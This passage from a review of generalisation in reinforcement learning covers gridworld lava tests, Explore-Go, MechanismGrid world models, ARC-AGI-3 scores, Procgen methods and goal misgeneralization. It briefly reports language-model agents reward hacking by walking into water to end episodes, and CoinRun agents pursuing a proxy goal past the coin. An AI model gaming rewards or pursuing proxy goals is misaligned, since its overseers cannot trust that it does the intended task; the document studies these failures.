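But the type of physical change does not determine whether a reactive policy is enough. Benad and colleagues also varied gravity and motor strength in a second walking task, built with different software. On new contexts within the training range, domain randomisation scored about 3,200, compared with 3,750 for the context-inferring agent and 4,600 for Amago. Adding the context to the policy's input by concatenation did not help, so the other two agents' higher scores may come partly from better learning methods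 or larger networks. In CARL's Walker experiment, by contrast, information about viscosity clearly helped.

### Effects that simulators leave out

A simulator contains only the physics that its designers programmed. The experiments on CARL and the Actuator Inversion Benchmark generally vary one or two quantities, hold them constant for an episode and give the agent precise measurements of its own motion. On a real robot, a motor may weaken as it heats up, sensors may be noisy, and several unknown quantities may change together. Simulated results therefore cannot establish whether a policy will work on the robot, even if it handles every friction value in the simulator.

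These experiments also cannot show how often real machines face conflicting contexts. Benad and colleagues mention reversed motor wiring, mirrored joints and mismatched coordinate systems as possible causes, and suggest testing their method on robots with such faults.

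## Gridworld experiments with new layouts and changed rules

A gridworld is a small board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. It is less realistic than a physics simulator but much easier to analyse. A computer can usually work out the best action in every cell, so researchers know the best possible return in each context and can tell whether a low return is due to a hard context or a bad policy. They can also move one wall or rotate the controls without changing anything else.

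Some of these changes, such as a moved wall, show on the board. Others, such as rotated controls, do not.

### A bridge that moves by one cell

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments for studying unsafe behaviour, includes a well-known test of how agents handle a visible change in layout. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava, which has a bridge across it. It trains on a single map, and in the test map the bridge is one cell higher or lower. The agent receives the whole map at every step as a grid of numbers, so it can always see where the lava is.

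Leike and colleagues trained agents for a million steps with two standard algorithms, Rainbow (an improved version of DQN) and A2C (which adjusts the policy directly). Even with the worst quarter of training runs excluded, Rainbow averaged a return of −72.5 on the test map and A2C averaged −78.5, while an agent that crosses safely earns a positive return. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

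The maps do not conflict, because a policy that finds the bridge and crosses it is optimal on all of them without memory. But a policy that always crosses in the same row earns just as much on the training map, so training does not favour responding to the lava's position. This is an extreme case of novelty, because the agent trains in only one context. Leike and colleagues point out that if the agent had trained on many lava maps, the test map would have been just another example and would not have required very strong generalisation.

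They describe two kinds of policy that could pass. One detects the lava and steers around it. The other follows the route that stays furthest from the lava on the training map, without reacting to the lava itself, and this margin can keep the agent safe if the layout changes slightly. Standard reinforcement learning favours neither, because it rewards the shortest safe route and gives no extra reward for a safety margin.

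The agents that kept bumping into a wall repeated a failed move, like the maze agents that Ghosh described. Leike and colleagues call their networks memoryless, though their Rainbow agent received two stacked transitions, which gave it a short memory. Memory could help an agent stuck at a wall, but not one that has already stepped into the lava.

Average return does not distinguish between these two failures. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) counts them separately, on 5 × 5 maps with one lava cell and one goal. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for touching the lava and 0 if it runs out of time after 50 steps. An agent that solves 90% of the maps and dies on the rest averages 0.8, as does one that solves 80% and times out on the rest. The paper treats a timeout as an acceptable failure and a step into the lava as a catastrophe.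 In a harder version, the agent sees only the 3 × 3 area around it and uncovers the map as it moves, so it may also have to search for the goal.

Language models can also fail the lava test. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), their returns were strongly negative before they trained on the task. Reinforcement learning then raised training and validation returns together for models of several sizes. In another environment from the same suite, the goal cell and the water cells both end the episode, and the smaller models learned to walk into the water as if it were the goal. The agent loses a point for each step, so entering the water early scored better than wandering. The training return was also poor, so unfamiliar maps did not cause the failure.

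### States the agent could have met in training

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, separate test maps by what the agent could have encountered in training. A state is reachable if at least one policy has some chance of arriving in it during training. A test context is reachable if it starts in a reachable state.

The main environment is Four Rooms, from the MiniGrid collection of gridworlds. The agent sees four connected rooms from above and has to walk to a goal. The positions of the doorways and the goal vary between contexts, as do the agent's starting position and direction. The agent can't move the doorways or the goal, so a test context is reachable exactly when some training context has them in the same places.

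If only the starting position is new, the agent could have walked there during training, so thorough exploration amounts to practising the test. To rule this out, Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 contexts and tested them on 200 others whose states the agents could not reach during training. At most 200 combinations of doorways and goal occurred in training, and none occurred in the test. Every state in a test episode was therefore new to the agent, even though both sets of contexts came from the same distribution.

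*Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier paper in the same line of work, points out that an agent can respond correctly in every state reachable during training and still do arbitrarily badly in unreachable ones. Yet agents that explore their training contexts more widely often do better in unreachable contexts too, including in earlier experiments by Weltevrede's group. It isn't obvious why exploring more of the training maps should help on new ones.

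Weltevrede and colleagues explain this with a toy example. The agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to move to the centre. Each of the four training contexts has a different starting arm and a different background colour. Once the agent has learned to go straight to the centre, it sees only four situations. In each of them, the colour and the agent's position both predict the right action perfectly, so training does not push the network to use position rather than colour.

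The agent can also move from arm to arm, so each of the four colours can occur with each of the four positions, which makes 16 reachable situations. A policy that uses only the colour is right in the four situations on the best routes but wrong in the other 12, so training on all 16 would reveal its errors. In the experiment, an agent trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, solved every training context but failed when the background was white. An agent trained on the wider range of situations learned to ignore the colour and succeeded.

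The extra situations help by breaking accidental links between what the agent sees and what it should do, even though they add no new colours, doorways or goals. Supervised learning uses data augmentation for the same purpose, for example by training a network on the same photograph in several tints.

### Exploring more is not always better

Visiting extra states can also lead DQN to learn inaccurate values. DQN estimates the value of an action partly from its own estimate for the state that follows. If the agent visits a state once while exploring and leaves without taking its preferred action, it never finds out what that action would have achieved, so its estimate depends on other estimates that may also be wrong.

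Because Four Rooms is small, Weltevrede and colleagues could compute the true value of every reachable state and measure the error in the estimated values. When they added a small share of random transitions to DQN's stored experience, training returns barely changed and returns in new contexts improved slightly, but the average error grew.

Their own method, also called Explore-Go, tries to widen the training data without this cost:

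1. At the start of each training episode, the agent explores for a random number of steps and ignores the reward.
2. Wherever it ends up becomes the starting state for the rest of the episode.
3. From there it pursues the goal as usual, and it learns only from this second part.

The agent therefore practises finishing the task from many more places. Across 20 random seeds, Explore-Go improved the returns of both DQN and PPO in unreachable contexts, even though the comparison counted the exploratory steps and the agents learned from less data. PPO performed worse in training with Explore-Go than without it, but better at test.

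An alternative that kept exploring throughout training visited more states and actions than Explore-Go but generalised worse and estimated values less accurately. Strengthening DQN's exploration bonus fifty-fold had much the same result. Weltevrede and colleagues note that these results do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Most of their tasks also involve reaching a particular place or position, which suits Explore-Go because it varies the starting point.

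Another experiment used a first-person 3D maze and a recurrent agent, which can remember earlier views. The agent scored about the same in training with or without Explore-Go, but Explore-Go clearly improved its returns in new contexts. An agent with memory can therefore also overfit to its training layouts. When the layout is visible, broader training may help a policy more than memory would.

### Changes that the board does not show

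Unlike a new layout, a change in the rules may leave the board looking exactly as it did before. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests DQN, A2C and PPO agents in a gridworld with one change at a time. In one condition, the agent starts on the right side of the board instead of the bottom, while the target and obstacles stay where they were. This change is fully observable to a reactive policy, so it resembles the new starting positions in Four Rooms.

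In another condition, obstacles that used to stand still move one cell at every step. The agent sees where each obstacle is, but a single view does not show which way it is heading. If the obstacles keep to a steady direction, memory now helps in a task that did not need it before.

A third condition changes the rewards. The penalty for a move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, the penalty for hitting an obstacle falls from 10 to 1, and the reward for reaching the target falls from 10 to 1. Hitting an obstacle was penalized as much as 100,000 moves before the change, and only as much as 10 after it. If the agent can continue after a collision, a detour of 15 extra moves to avoid one changes from clearly right to wrong. The change is not visible on the board, so a policy that cannot use the rewards it receives cannot respond to it. Even a policy with memory would have to hit an obstacle, or at least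 make a few moves, to detect it.

### MechanismGrid and its hidden motion rules

Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Adapt*, built a larger test around hidden rules. In MechanismGrid, the agent moves among obstacles on a 17 × 17 board with five commands: up, down, left, right and wait. A motion rule determines what the commands do. It stays fixed throughout the task and doesn't change how the board looks. One rule turns every command 90 degrees clockwise, another reflects movements horizontally, and a third adds a wind that blows the agent one cell south.

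The training data contain nine rules, including ordinary movement, each applied alone. The test uses new maps and combines the rules in ten pairs that never occurred in training. For example, if a quarter turn clockwise is combined with the south wind, pressing up in open space moves the agent one cell right and one down, but with a three-quarter turn it moves one cell left and one down. Contexts conflict in this way when the same picture and the same command lead to different places.

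Yan and colleagues trained a world model rather than a reactive reinforcement learning policy. The model predicts a compressed version of the next image from the current image and a command. It can also receive up to 256 transitions from the test environment, each consisting of an image, a random command and the image that followed. These transitions are its only information about the rule, and its weights stay fixed. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the image with the agent in the right cell than to the image with the agent in any other free cell.

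With no transitions, the model predicted 31.6% of outcomes correctly on the unseen pairs. With 256, it predicted 69.3%.

The low score without transitions could mean that the model was poor or that the image lacked the necessary information. The list of test pairs suggests that the image lacked the information. If reflection swaps left and right, and combined rules add their effects, pressing up in open space has at least eight different outcomes across the ten pairs. No outcome occurs under more than two pairs, so even a predictor that knew the complete list would be right only 20% of the time for that command. Other cases, such as waiting, are easier to predict.

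More training also did little to improve predictions made without transitions. Yan and colleagues compared models across a 5,000-fold range of training compute. Accuracy without transitions rose only from 30.5% to 34.6%, while accuracy with 256 transitions rose from 30.5% to 69.1%. The comparison also suggests that lack of practice doesn't explain the 31.6% figure. The models behind that figure had almost no practice at predicting without transitions, but the models in the compute comparison trained for that case regularly and did hardly any better.

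### Shuffling the actions

The model might use the 256 transitions to learn the rule or to recognise the map, or it might simply benefit from seeing more images. Yan and colleagues tested these possibilities on a separate set of models, altering the transitions while keeping the models, maps and tasks the same.

They also used the world model to choose actions. A planner generates many sequences of commands, uses the model to predict where each one leads, and favours those predicted to end nearest the goal. It executes one command, receives the new image and plans again. The agent has 28 commands to reach the goal.

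| Transitions given to the model | Correct predictions (%) | Goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 7.7 |
| Right rule, same map | 69.1 | 42.3 |
| Right rule, different map | 69.1 | 40.8 |
| Wrong rule, same map | 22.0 | 2.4 |
| Right rule, actions shuffled | 40.2 | 7.4 |
| Right rule, resulting images shuffled | 29.2 | 6.5 |
| One transition repeated 256 times | 36.8 | 8.2 |
| Right rule, order reversed | 69.1 | 42.3 |

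Transitions from another map with the right rule work almost as well as those from the same map, so the model does not depend on recognising the map. Transitions from the same map with a wrong rule are worse than none, because they give the model evidence for the wrong answer when it would otherwise have to guess.

The shuffled-action control shows most clearly that the transitions are useful because they link each action to its result. Yan and colleagues moved each action to the next transition in the list and the last action to the first. The model still received every image and every action, and each pair of images still showed a real movement, but the recorded action was usually not the one that had caused it. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 40.2%, and the share of goals reached fell from 42.3% to 7.4%, slightly below the share reached with no transitions.

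Accuracy stayed somewhat above the level without transitions, probably because shuffling leaves some information intact. For example, the image pairs still show that the agent keeps drifting south. With five equally likely commands, about a fifth of the transitions also get the right command by chance. Neither helped the planner, which has to predict what each command will do.

Repeating one transition 256 times adds little because one movement rarely identifies the rule. If pressing up moves the agent up, the rule can't be one of the rotations, but it could still be ordinary movement or a rule that matters only at walls or for sideways moves. With random commands, the agent needs about ten transitions on average to try all four directions, and more if the rule depends on its position.

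### What a world model implies about reactive policies

These results come from a world model and a planner, so they do not measure how a trained reactive policy would perform. But without transitions, the planner chooses each command from only the current image and the goal, so it is a reactive policy, though not one trained with rewards. With a fixed set of transitions, it is a context-conditioned policy. The difference between 7.7% and 42.3% shows how much this planner benefited from information about the context.

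Other reactive policies might do better. One trained with rewards might learn to press buttons at random when it cannot determine the rule, as in the swapped-controls corridor, or to take a route on which its position reveals the rule. Yan and colleagues did not train such a policy, so the best possible reactive score in MechanismGrid is unknown. A trained reactive policy would still receive the same image, and the image does not contain the rule.

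The planner also gets its information from random transitions collected before the task begins, so the agent uses none of its 28 commands to gather it. An agent that had to discover the rule during the task would have less time to reach the goal.

### Failures that remain when the rule is observable

Even with all 256 transitions, the model predicts wrongly on about 30% of the test cases for unseen pairs. Some of these errors occur because the pairs are new to it. As training compute grew, the error in its predicted images kept falling on training data but eventually rose again on the unseen pairs. The planner's gain from having transitions peaked at 45.9 percentage points and fell to 26.6 at the largest compute budget. Yan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model fits single rules more closely but gets worse at combining them.

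One rule blocks sideways movement in every second row. In a related test, Yan and colleagues left this rule out of training and then supplied transitions that followed it. Overall accuracy improved, but it fell in the cases where the agent should have been blocked, because the model often predicted that the agent would pass through.

KeyDoor, their other gridworld, is a 15 × 15 board on which the agent has to fetch a key to open a door. The motion rules are again hidden and the test uses unseen combinations, but here the training data include some combinations. The largest budget, 256 transitions, raised prediction accuracy by 75.7 percentage points. The benefit for reaching the goal grew much less, by 23.4 points between the smallest and largest budgets.

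The cause appears to be how the planner used the predictions. When Yan and colleagues replaced the planner's learned estimate of the distance to the goal with the true distance, and matched each prediction to a definite board position, the agent reached the goal nearly every time at the larger compute budgets. In MechanismGrid, the same replacement raised success but did not remove the decline at high compute. An agent can therefore score poorly on a task with hidden rules because of a component that plays no role in inferring those rules.

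Transitions also help outside grids. In a task where the agent pushes a point mass, Yan and colleagues multiplied the force by −3, −2, 2 or 3 in training and by −4 or 4 at test. Negative values reverse the push, like the inverted actuators in Benad and colleagues' benchmark. Training included both signs, so only the strength of the push was new at test. The model picked the right next image out of 64 candidates 11.7% of the time without transitions and 32.9% of the time with 256.

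### ARC-AGI-3, where the goal is hidden too

In MechanismGrid the agent receives an image of its goal. The games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, do not provide one. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions at each step. It gets no rules, list of objects or description of what counts as winning. It has to discover these by acting, then use what it has learned on harder levels of the same game.

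The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number that people needed when they first played it. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Wasted exploration therefore lowers the score, unlike in MechanismGrid, where transitions did not count against the agent.

Scores have risen quickly. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26% and people scored 100%. By July, the best model in the standard test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 7.78%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results of 4 December, in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard test and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a version that lets a model keep more of its earlier work.

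Much of the difference between scores depends on what information the model retains. In the standard test, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the alternative, software called a provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model under both conditions, at several levels of reasoning effort. Faisal reports two newer comparisons.

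| Model | Own notes only (%) | Reasoning preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from medium to maximum added 24 points when the model had only its notes, but almost nothing when its reasoning was preserved. An earlier experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had given similar evidence. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the two settings kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official test.

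None of these agents is reactive, not even those with only their notes, so the table does not show how a policy without memory would do. The two conditions also differ in more than stored observations. Preserved reasoning saves the model from repeating work, and some of the improvement may come from that.

Still, an agent that saw only the current grid could not work out during a game what a button does. It also could not learn what counts as winning, because that requires remembering what happened just before a level ended. But it might succeed in a game like one it trained on.

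Several of the best systems store what they learn as explicit rules. Zeng and colleagues built a system that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the benchmark's public games with this system and 13.33% without it. Part of that gain comes from second attempts, because the system used a higher effort setting to replay any game on which it had scored below 80, and kept the better result.

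*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition while running offline on a single graphics card. Its agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, useful scripts and hypotheses they have ruled out. The list of failed hypotheses serves the same purpose as remembering wrong guesses in the clothing experiment. The system trains no weights on the test games, so everything it learns about a new game is in its files and recent context.

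## Procedurally generated games: CoinRun and Procgen

A level generator is a program that builds game levels from random numbers. It can supply billions of levels, whereas a gridworld experiment typically uses a few hundred maps. Researchers can therefore vary the number of levels an agent trains on and measure how well it plays new ones.

The generator starts from a whole number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. The seed determines a sequence of pseudorandom numbers, which the generator uses to make every choice the designers left open. In the platform game CoinRun, the generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections, the length and height of each, and how often obstacles appear.

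Researchers can separate training levels from test levels by using different seeds. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes the usual split for Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. Agents train on levels from seeds 0 to 199 and are tested on levels from seed 200 onwards. Some studies draw test seeds from the full range, but there are billions of seeds, so a training level almost never appears in testing.

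In a contextual MDP, the seed would be the context. The agent sees the level but not the seed. Training and test levels come from the same distribution, so comparing performance on them measures interpolation.

### CoinRun and the number of levels

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa et al., 2018) found that, in some games, training on generated levels let agents handle new levels from the same generator. Later that year, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how many training levels agents need to do this.

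In CoinRun, the agent's character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills it, and the coin is the only reward. The agent receives one 64 × 64 image per step. A single image does not show how fast the character is moving, so two small squares painted in the corner encode its velocity. The policy is therefore strictly reactive but has nearly all the information it needs.

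*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained CoinRun agents with PPO for 256 million steps, using sets of 100 to 16,000 levels as well as an unlimited supply. It compared a small three-layer network with a deeper one called IMPALA. The scores are percentages of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network: training | New levels | Deeper network: training | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
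| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved almost every training level and failed on a third of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the gap between the deeper network's success rates on training and new levels shrank to about 2 percentage points. The sampling bound would require millions of levels for a network of this size.

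The small network's gap also shrank, from 33 points to 2, but about a third of that change came from a lower training score, because the network could not fit thousands of levels as well as a hundred.

The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a companion experiment, agents with a recurrent memory searched random mazes, seeing only the 9 × 9 cells around them. Agents trained on 4,000 mazes solved 93% of those mazes and 78% of new ones. The gap fell to about one percentage point only when they trained on 64,000 mazes.

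### Sixteen games

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to the 16 games of Procgen. All of them use the same 15 actions and the same image size. Four matter most here:

- In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese.
- In Heist, a thief collects coloured keys and opens matching locks to reach a gem.
- In BigFish, a fish grows by eating smaller fish and dies if it touches a larger one.
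- In Dodgeball, the player throws balls at enemies in a room whose walls are deadly.

The standard agent has no memory and receives a single frame, without the squares that showed velocity in the original CoinRun. The recommended test protocol trains the agent on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard setting, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy one.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training scores also rose once the set was large enough, which rarely happens in supervised learning. This is probably because a large set includes easy levels, where agents learn skills that help with harder ones.

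In another experiment, the agent always played the same levels in the same order, moving on when it finished one, which is how researchers usually train agents on Atari. It became competent on the first several levels of most games. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that it had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

### How much of the gap remains

Procgen scores use different scales, so researchers usually normalise them. Zero is the score of an agent trained with its images blanked out, and 1 is roughly the best possible score. Zisselman and colleagues published training and test scores for all 16 games on the easy setting, from which these averages follow:

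| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| ExpGen with IDAAC | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.06 |

ExpGen with IDAAC, which combines two methods explained below, removes about 70% of PPO's gap but still falls 0.42 short of the best possible score on new levels. Most of that shortfall is also present in training, so by 2023 overfitting was no longer the main limit on the best of these agents' average scores. Scores varied widely between games, though. On Dodgeball, where the maximum is 19, no method in the comparison scored above 4.2 on new levels.

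Recent papers often change the setting, so their scores are not comparable with those in this table. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), for example, trains agents on a fixed set of one million recorded transitions per game. The comparisons in the next section include MuZero, which plans with a learned model.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, September 2026) tested ordinary PPO agents again and, unlike most earlier work, used completely random play on the same levels as a control. After 25 million steps on Heist, PPO scored 6.94 on its training levels, roughly double random play's 3.54. On new levels it scored 3.00, not measurably different from random play's 3.15.

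PPO learns a probability for each action. Using the same trained network, Keshari also compared sampling from those probabilities with always taking the most likely action. On new levels of Miner, a digging game, sampling scored 5.93, always taking the most likely action scored 0.60, and random play scored 1.17. These agents had trained for only 8 million steps, and their action probabilities were still spread out.

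As in the clothing experiment, always taking the most likely action may make the agent repeat a failed move. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but did not test it in isolation. Some Procgen buttons do the same thing, which could also distort which action is ranked most likely, but grouping equivalent buttons did not raise the scores.

Sampling actions can also lower the score. In FruitBot, where the player steers through gaps in walls, always taking the most likely action scored higher in all six runs. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the agent chose its actions. Keshari examined the code from twelve Procgen projects and found that nine sampled actions during evaluation without explicitly setting that option.

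### Features that identify a level

An agent that trains on 200 levels can learn to recognise them. For example, it might identify level 57 by its background and jump early because that works there. Cobbe and colleagues tested several standard ways to reduce memorisation on 500 CoinRun levels. Penalising large weights, randomly switching off parts of the network, normalising its internal signals and covering patches of the image with random colours all improved scores on new levels. Combining several of these methods helped only slightly more than the best one alone, which suggests that they address similar causes. Adding randomness to the actions during training helped more than any of these methods.

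Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more specific cause. PPO trains a policy together with a value function, which predicts the agent's future return. The two usually share one network, and Raileanu and Fergus argue that the value function forces this network to learn features that identify levels.

Their example is Ninja, a platform game in which the goal is always to the right. Two levels open with scenes that differ only in colours and backgrounds, and the best action is the same in both. But a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a reward of 10 at the end and Procgen's usual discount factor of 0.999, the opening scenes have values of 9.76 and 9.51. Neither scene shows how long its level is, so the network can predict the difference only by associating each background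 with a length. The policy shares the features learned this way, which are useless or misleading on new levels.

Using two separate networks is the obvious remedy, but it had failed before. The policy's own training signal is noisy, and without help from the value function the policy barely learned at all on many games. Raileanu and Fergus therefore built DAAC, in which:

1. One network learns only the value function.
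2. A second network learns the policy and also predicts the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than what the policy would usually do.
3. Errors in the value function never change the policy network.

In the Ninja example, moving right has a similar advantage in both levels even though their values differ, so training the network to predict advantage rather than value encourages less memorisation of backgrounds.

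Across all 16 games, with PPO's score set to 100, DAAC scored 162 on new levels and 131 on training levels. The gain on new levels is twice the gain on training levels, so about half of it probably reflects better learning in general. IDAAC adds a penalty that discourages the policy network from encoding how far through a level the agent is. It scored 164 on new levels, and its two-point lead over DAAC is well within the variation between runs, so the separate networks account for nearly all of the improvement.

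The strongest evidence for their explanation is that a version of DAAC that predicted advantages but kept a single shared network generalised worse than DAAC on the four games they tested. They also found that PPO agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately and generalised better. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because values are harder to memorise for 10,000 levels than for 200, whether or not memorising them affects the policy.

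DAAC is still reactive, so a policy without memory can generalise much better when only its training changes. This means that not every failure on new levels comes from missing information.

### Whether memory helps

Adding memory to the standard agent has helped little. Cobbe and colleagues compared their single-frame agent with one that saw the last four frames and one with a recurrent network, and the three performed about equally well in most games. The recurrent agent did better in Jumper, where a rabbit has to find its way around a large level, but trained unreliably in Leaper and Ninja. Memory made little difference partly because Cobbe and colleagues designed the games to require little of it. They also provide variants with larger worlds or a restricted view, in which agents do need memory.

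In the standard Maze, where the whole maze is visible, Zisselman and colleagues found that adding a recurrent memory to PPO raised its training score from 9.1 to 9.5 out of 10, while its test score went from 5.6 to 5.4. In Jumper, memory also reduced the score on new levels when the agent trained on only 200 levels. As in the hidden mazes described earlier, the agent may use its memory to memorise the training levels.

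### LEEP: randomising where policies disagree

LEEP, the algorithm from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, keeps the policy reactive but tries to make it random in the right places. It is a rough way of solving the epistemic POMDP. With 200 training levels it works as follows:

1. Draw 200 levels at random from the training set, allowing repeats. Do this four times, to get four overlapping sets. Each contains about 127 different levels.
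2. Train one policy on each set with PPO.
3. Form a combined policy. For each action, take the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, then rescale these numbers so that they add up to 1.
4. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined one.
5. At test time, act with the combined policy.

Suppose an agent in a maze can move in four directions, and each of four policies gives one direction a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. If all four policies favour up, LEEP's combined policy goes up 97% of the time. If three favour up and one favours right, it goes up and right just under 50% of the time each, whereas an average of the four policies would go right only 25% of the time. LEEP gives a high probability to a direction that only one policy favours because it may be the way out. In Maze, the version that averaged the policies did worse on new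 levels.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games, chosen for the large gap between scores on training levels and scores on new ones. LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish it matched PPO, and its results varied less between runs. The gap was smaller for LEEP than for PPO in all four games.

The clearest result came from a Maze experiment with only 50 training levels. As PPO's training score rose, its score on new mazes fell below that of the untrained network, which moved at random. Random movement finds the cheese in some mazes, especially small ones, while a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action can get stuck. LEEP avoided this decline.

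Zisselman and colleagues later ran LEEP on all 16 games, with mixed results. In StarPilot, a shooting game, it scored 3.2 on new levels against PPO's 24.9. But it scored only 5.3 on the training levels, where PPO scored 29.0, so it had mostly failed to learn the game. In Dodgeball, it was slightly behind PPO after 25 million training steps and ahead after 50 million.

### ExpGen: exploring when policies disagree

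Random moves are a slow way to search a maze. Zisselman and colleagues designed ExpGen to search more systematically when the agent is unsure:

1. Train ten reactive policies to maximise the game's reward.
2. Train another policy, with a recurrent memory, to explore. It ignores the game's reward and earns its own for reaching screens that look different from earlier ones in the same episode.
3. At each step of a new level, compare the actions that the ten policies choose. If enough of them agree, take that action.
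4. If they disagree, let the exploration policy take over for a random number of steps, then check again. The random number stops the agent from going back and forth between two places forever.

The number of votes needed varies by game, from one in CoinRun to six in Maze and eight in Heist. When only one vote is needed, agreement is automatic, so the agent in effect never has to explore in CoinRun and the four other games with that setting.

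These are the scores on the four games that LEEP's designers chose:

| Game (maximum) | PPO, training | PPO, new levels | LEEP, new levels | IDAAC, new levels | ExpGen, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (10) | 9.1 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist (10) | 6.1 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish (40) | 8.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball (19) | 6.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The pattern suggests that the gap has different causes in different games. In BigFish, colours and backgrounds do not change what the agent should do, so IDAAC, which discourages the policy from learning features that identify a level, helps a great deal, and exploration adds little. In Maze and Heist, each level needs a different route, so the agent has to read the layout and cannot ignore what makes a level unique. A way to recover from misreading the layout therefore helps more. None of the methods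 does well in Dodgeball, and Zisselman and colleagues suggest that it may need a different approach.

When random moves replaced the exploration policy, the score on new mazes fell from 8.2 to 6.2. So the group of ten policies contributed a little, and most of the improvement over PPO came from exploring well.

Having memory seems to matter less than what an agent learns to use it for. In Maze, the exploration policy needed its memory to search thoroughly, and it still worked on new levels. The same kind of memory did not help an agent trained to reach the cheese.

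### The moved coin

In all of these experiments, the agent scores poorly on new levels because it lacks the skill to play them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a different failure, in which the agent plays skillfully but goes to the wrong place.

In one experiment, reactive PPO agents were trained on CoinRun, where the coin is always against the wall at the right-hand end, and then tested on levels with the coin in a random accessible spot. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

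On the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so training cannot separate them, and the agent learns whichever is easier for the network. More levels of the same kind do not help. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, far more than ordinary CoinRun requires. The agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent, and *CoinRun* suggests that the difference may only reflect better survival skills.

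When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents ignored it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the value function had learned to predict a reward at the end wall, giving high values to scenes at the end of a level whether or not the coin was there. The policy had learned to go right rather than to seek these high values. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the predicted value was highest just before the wall.

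Other games gave similar results:

- In Maze, an agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- In a variant of Heist, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

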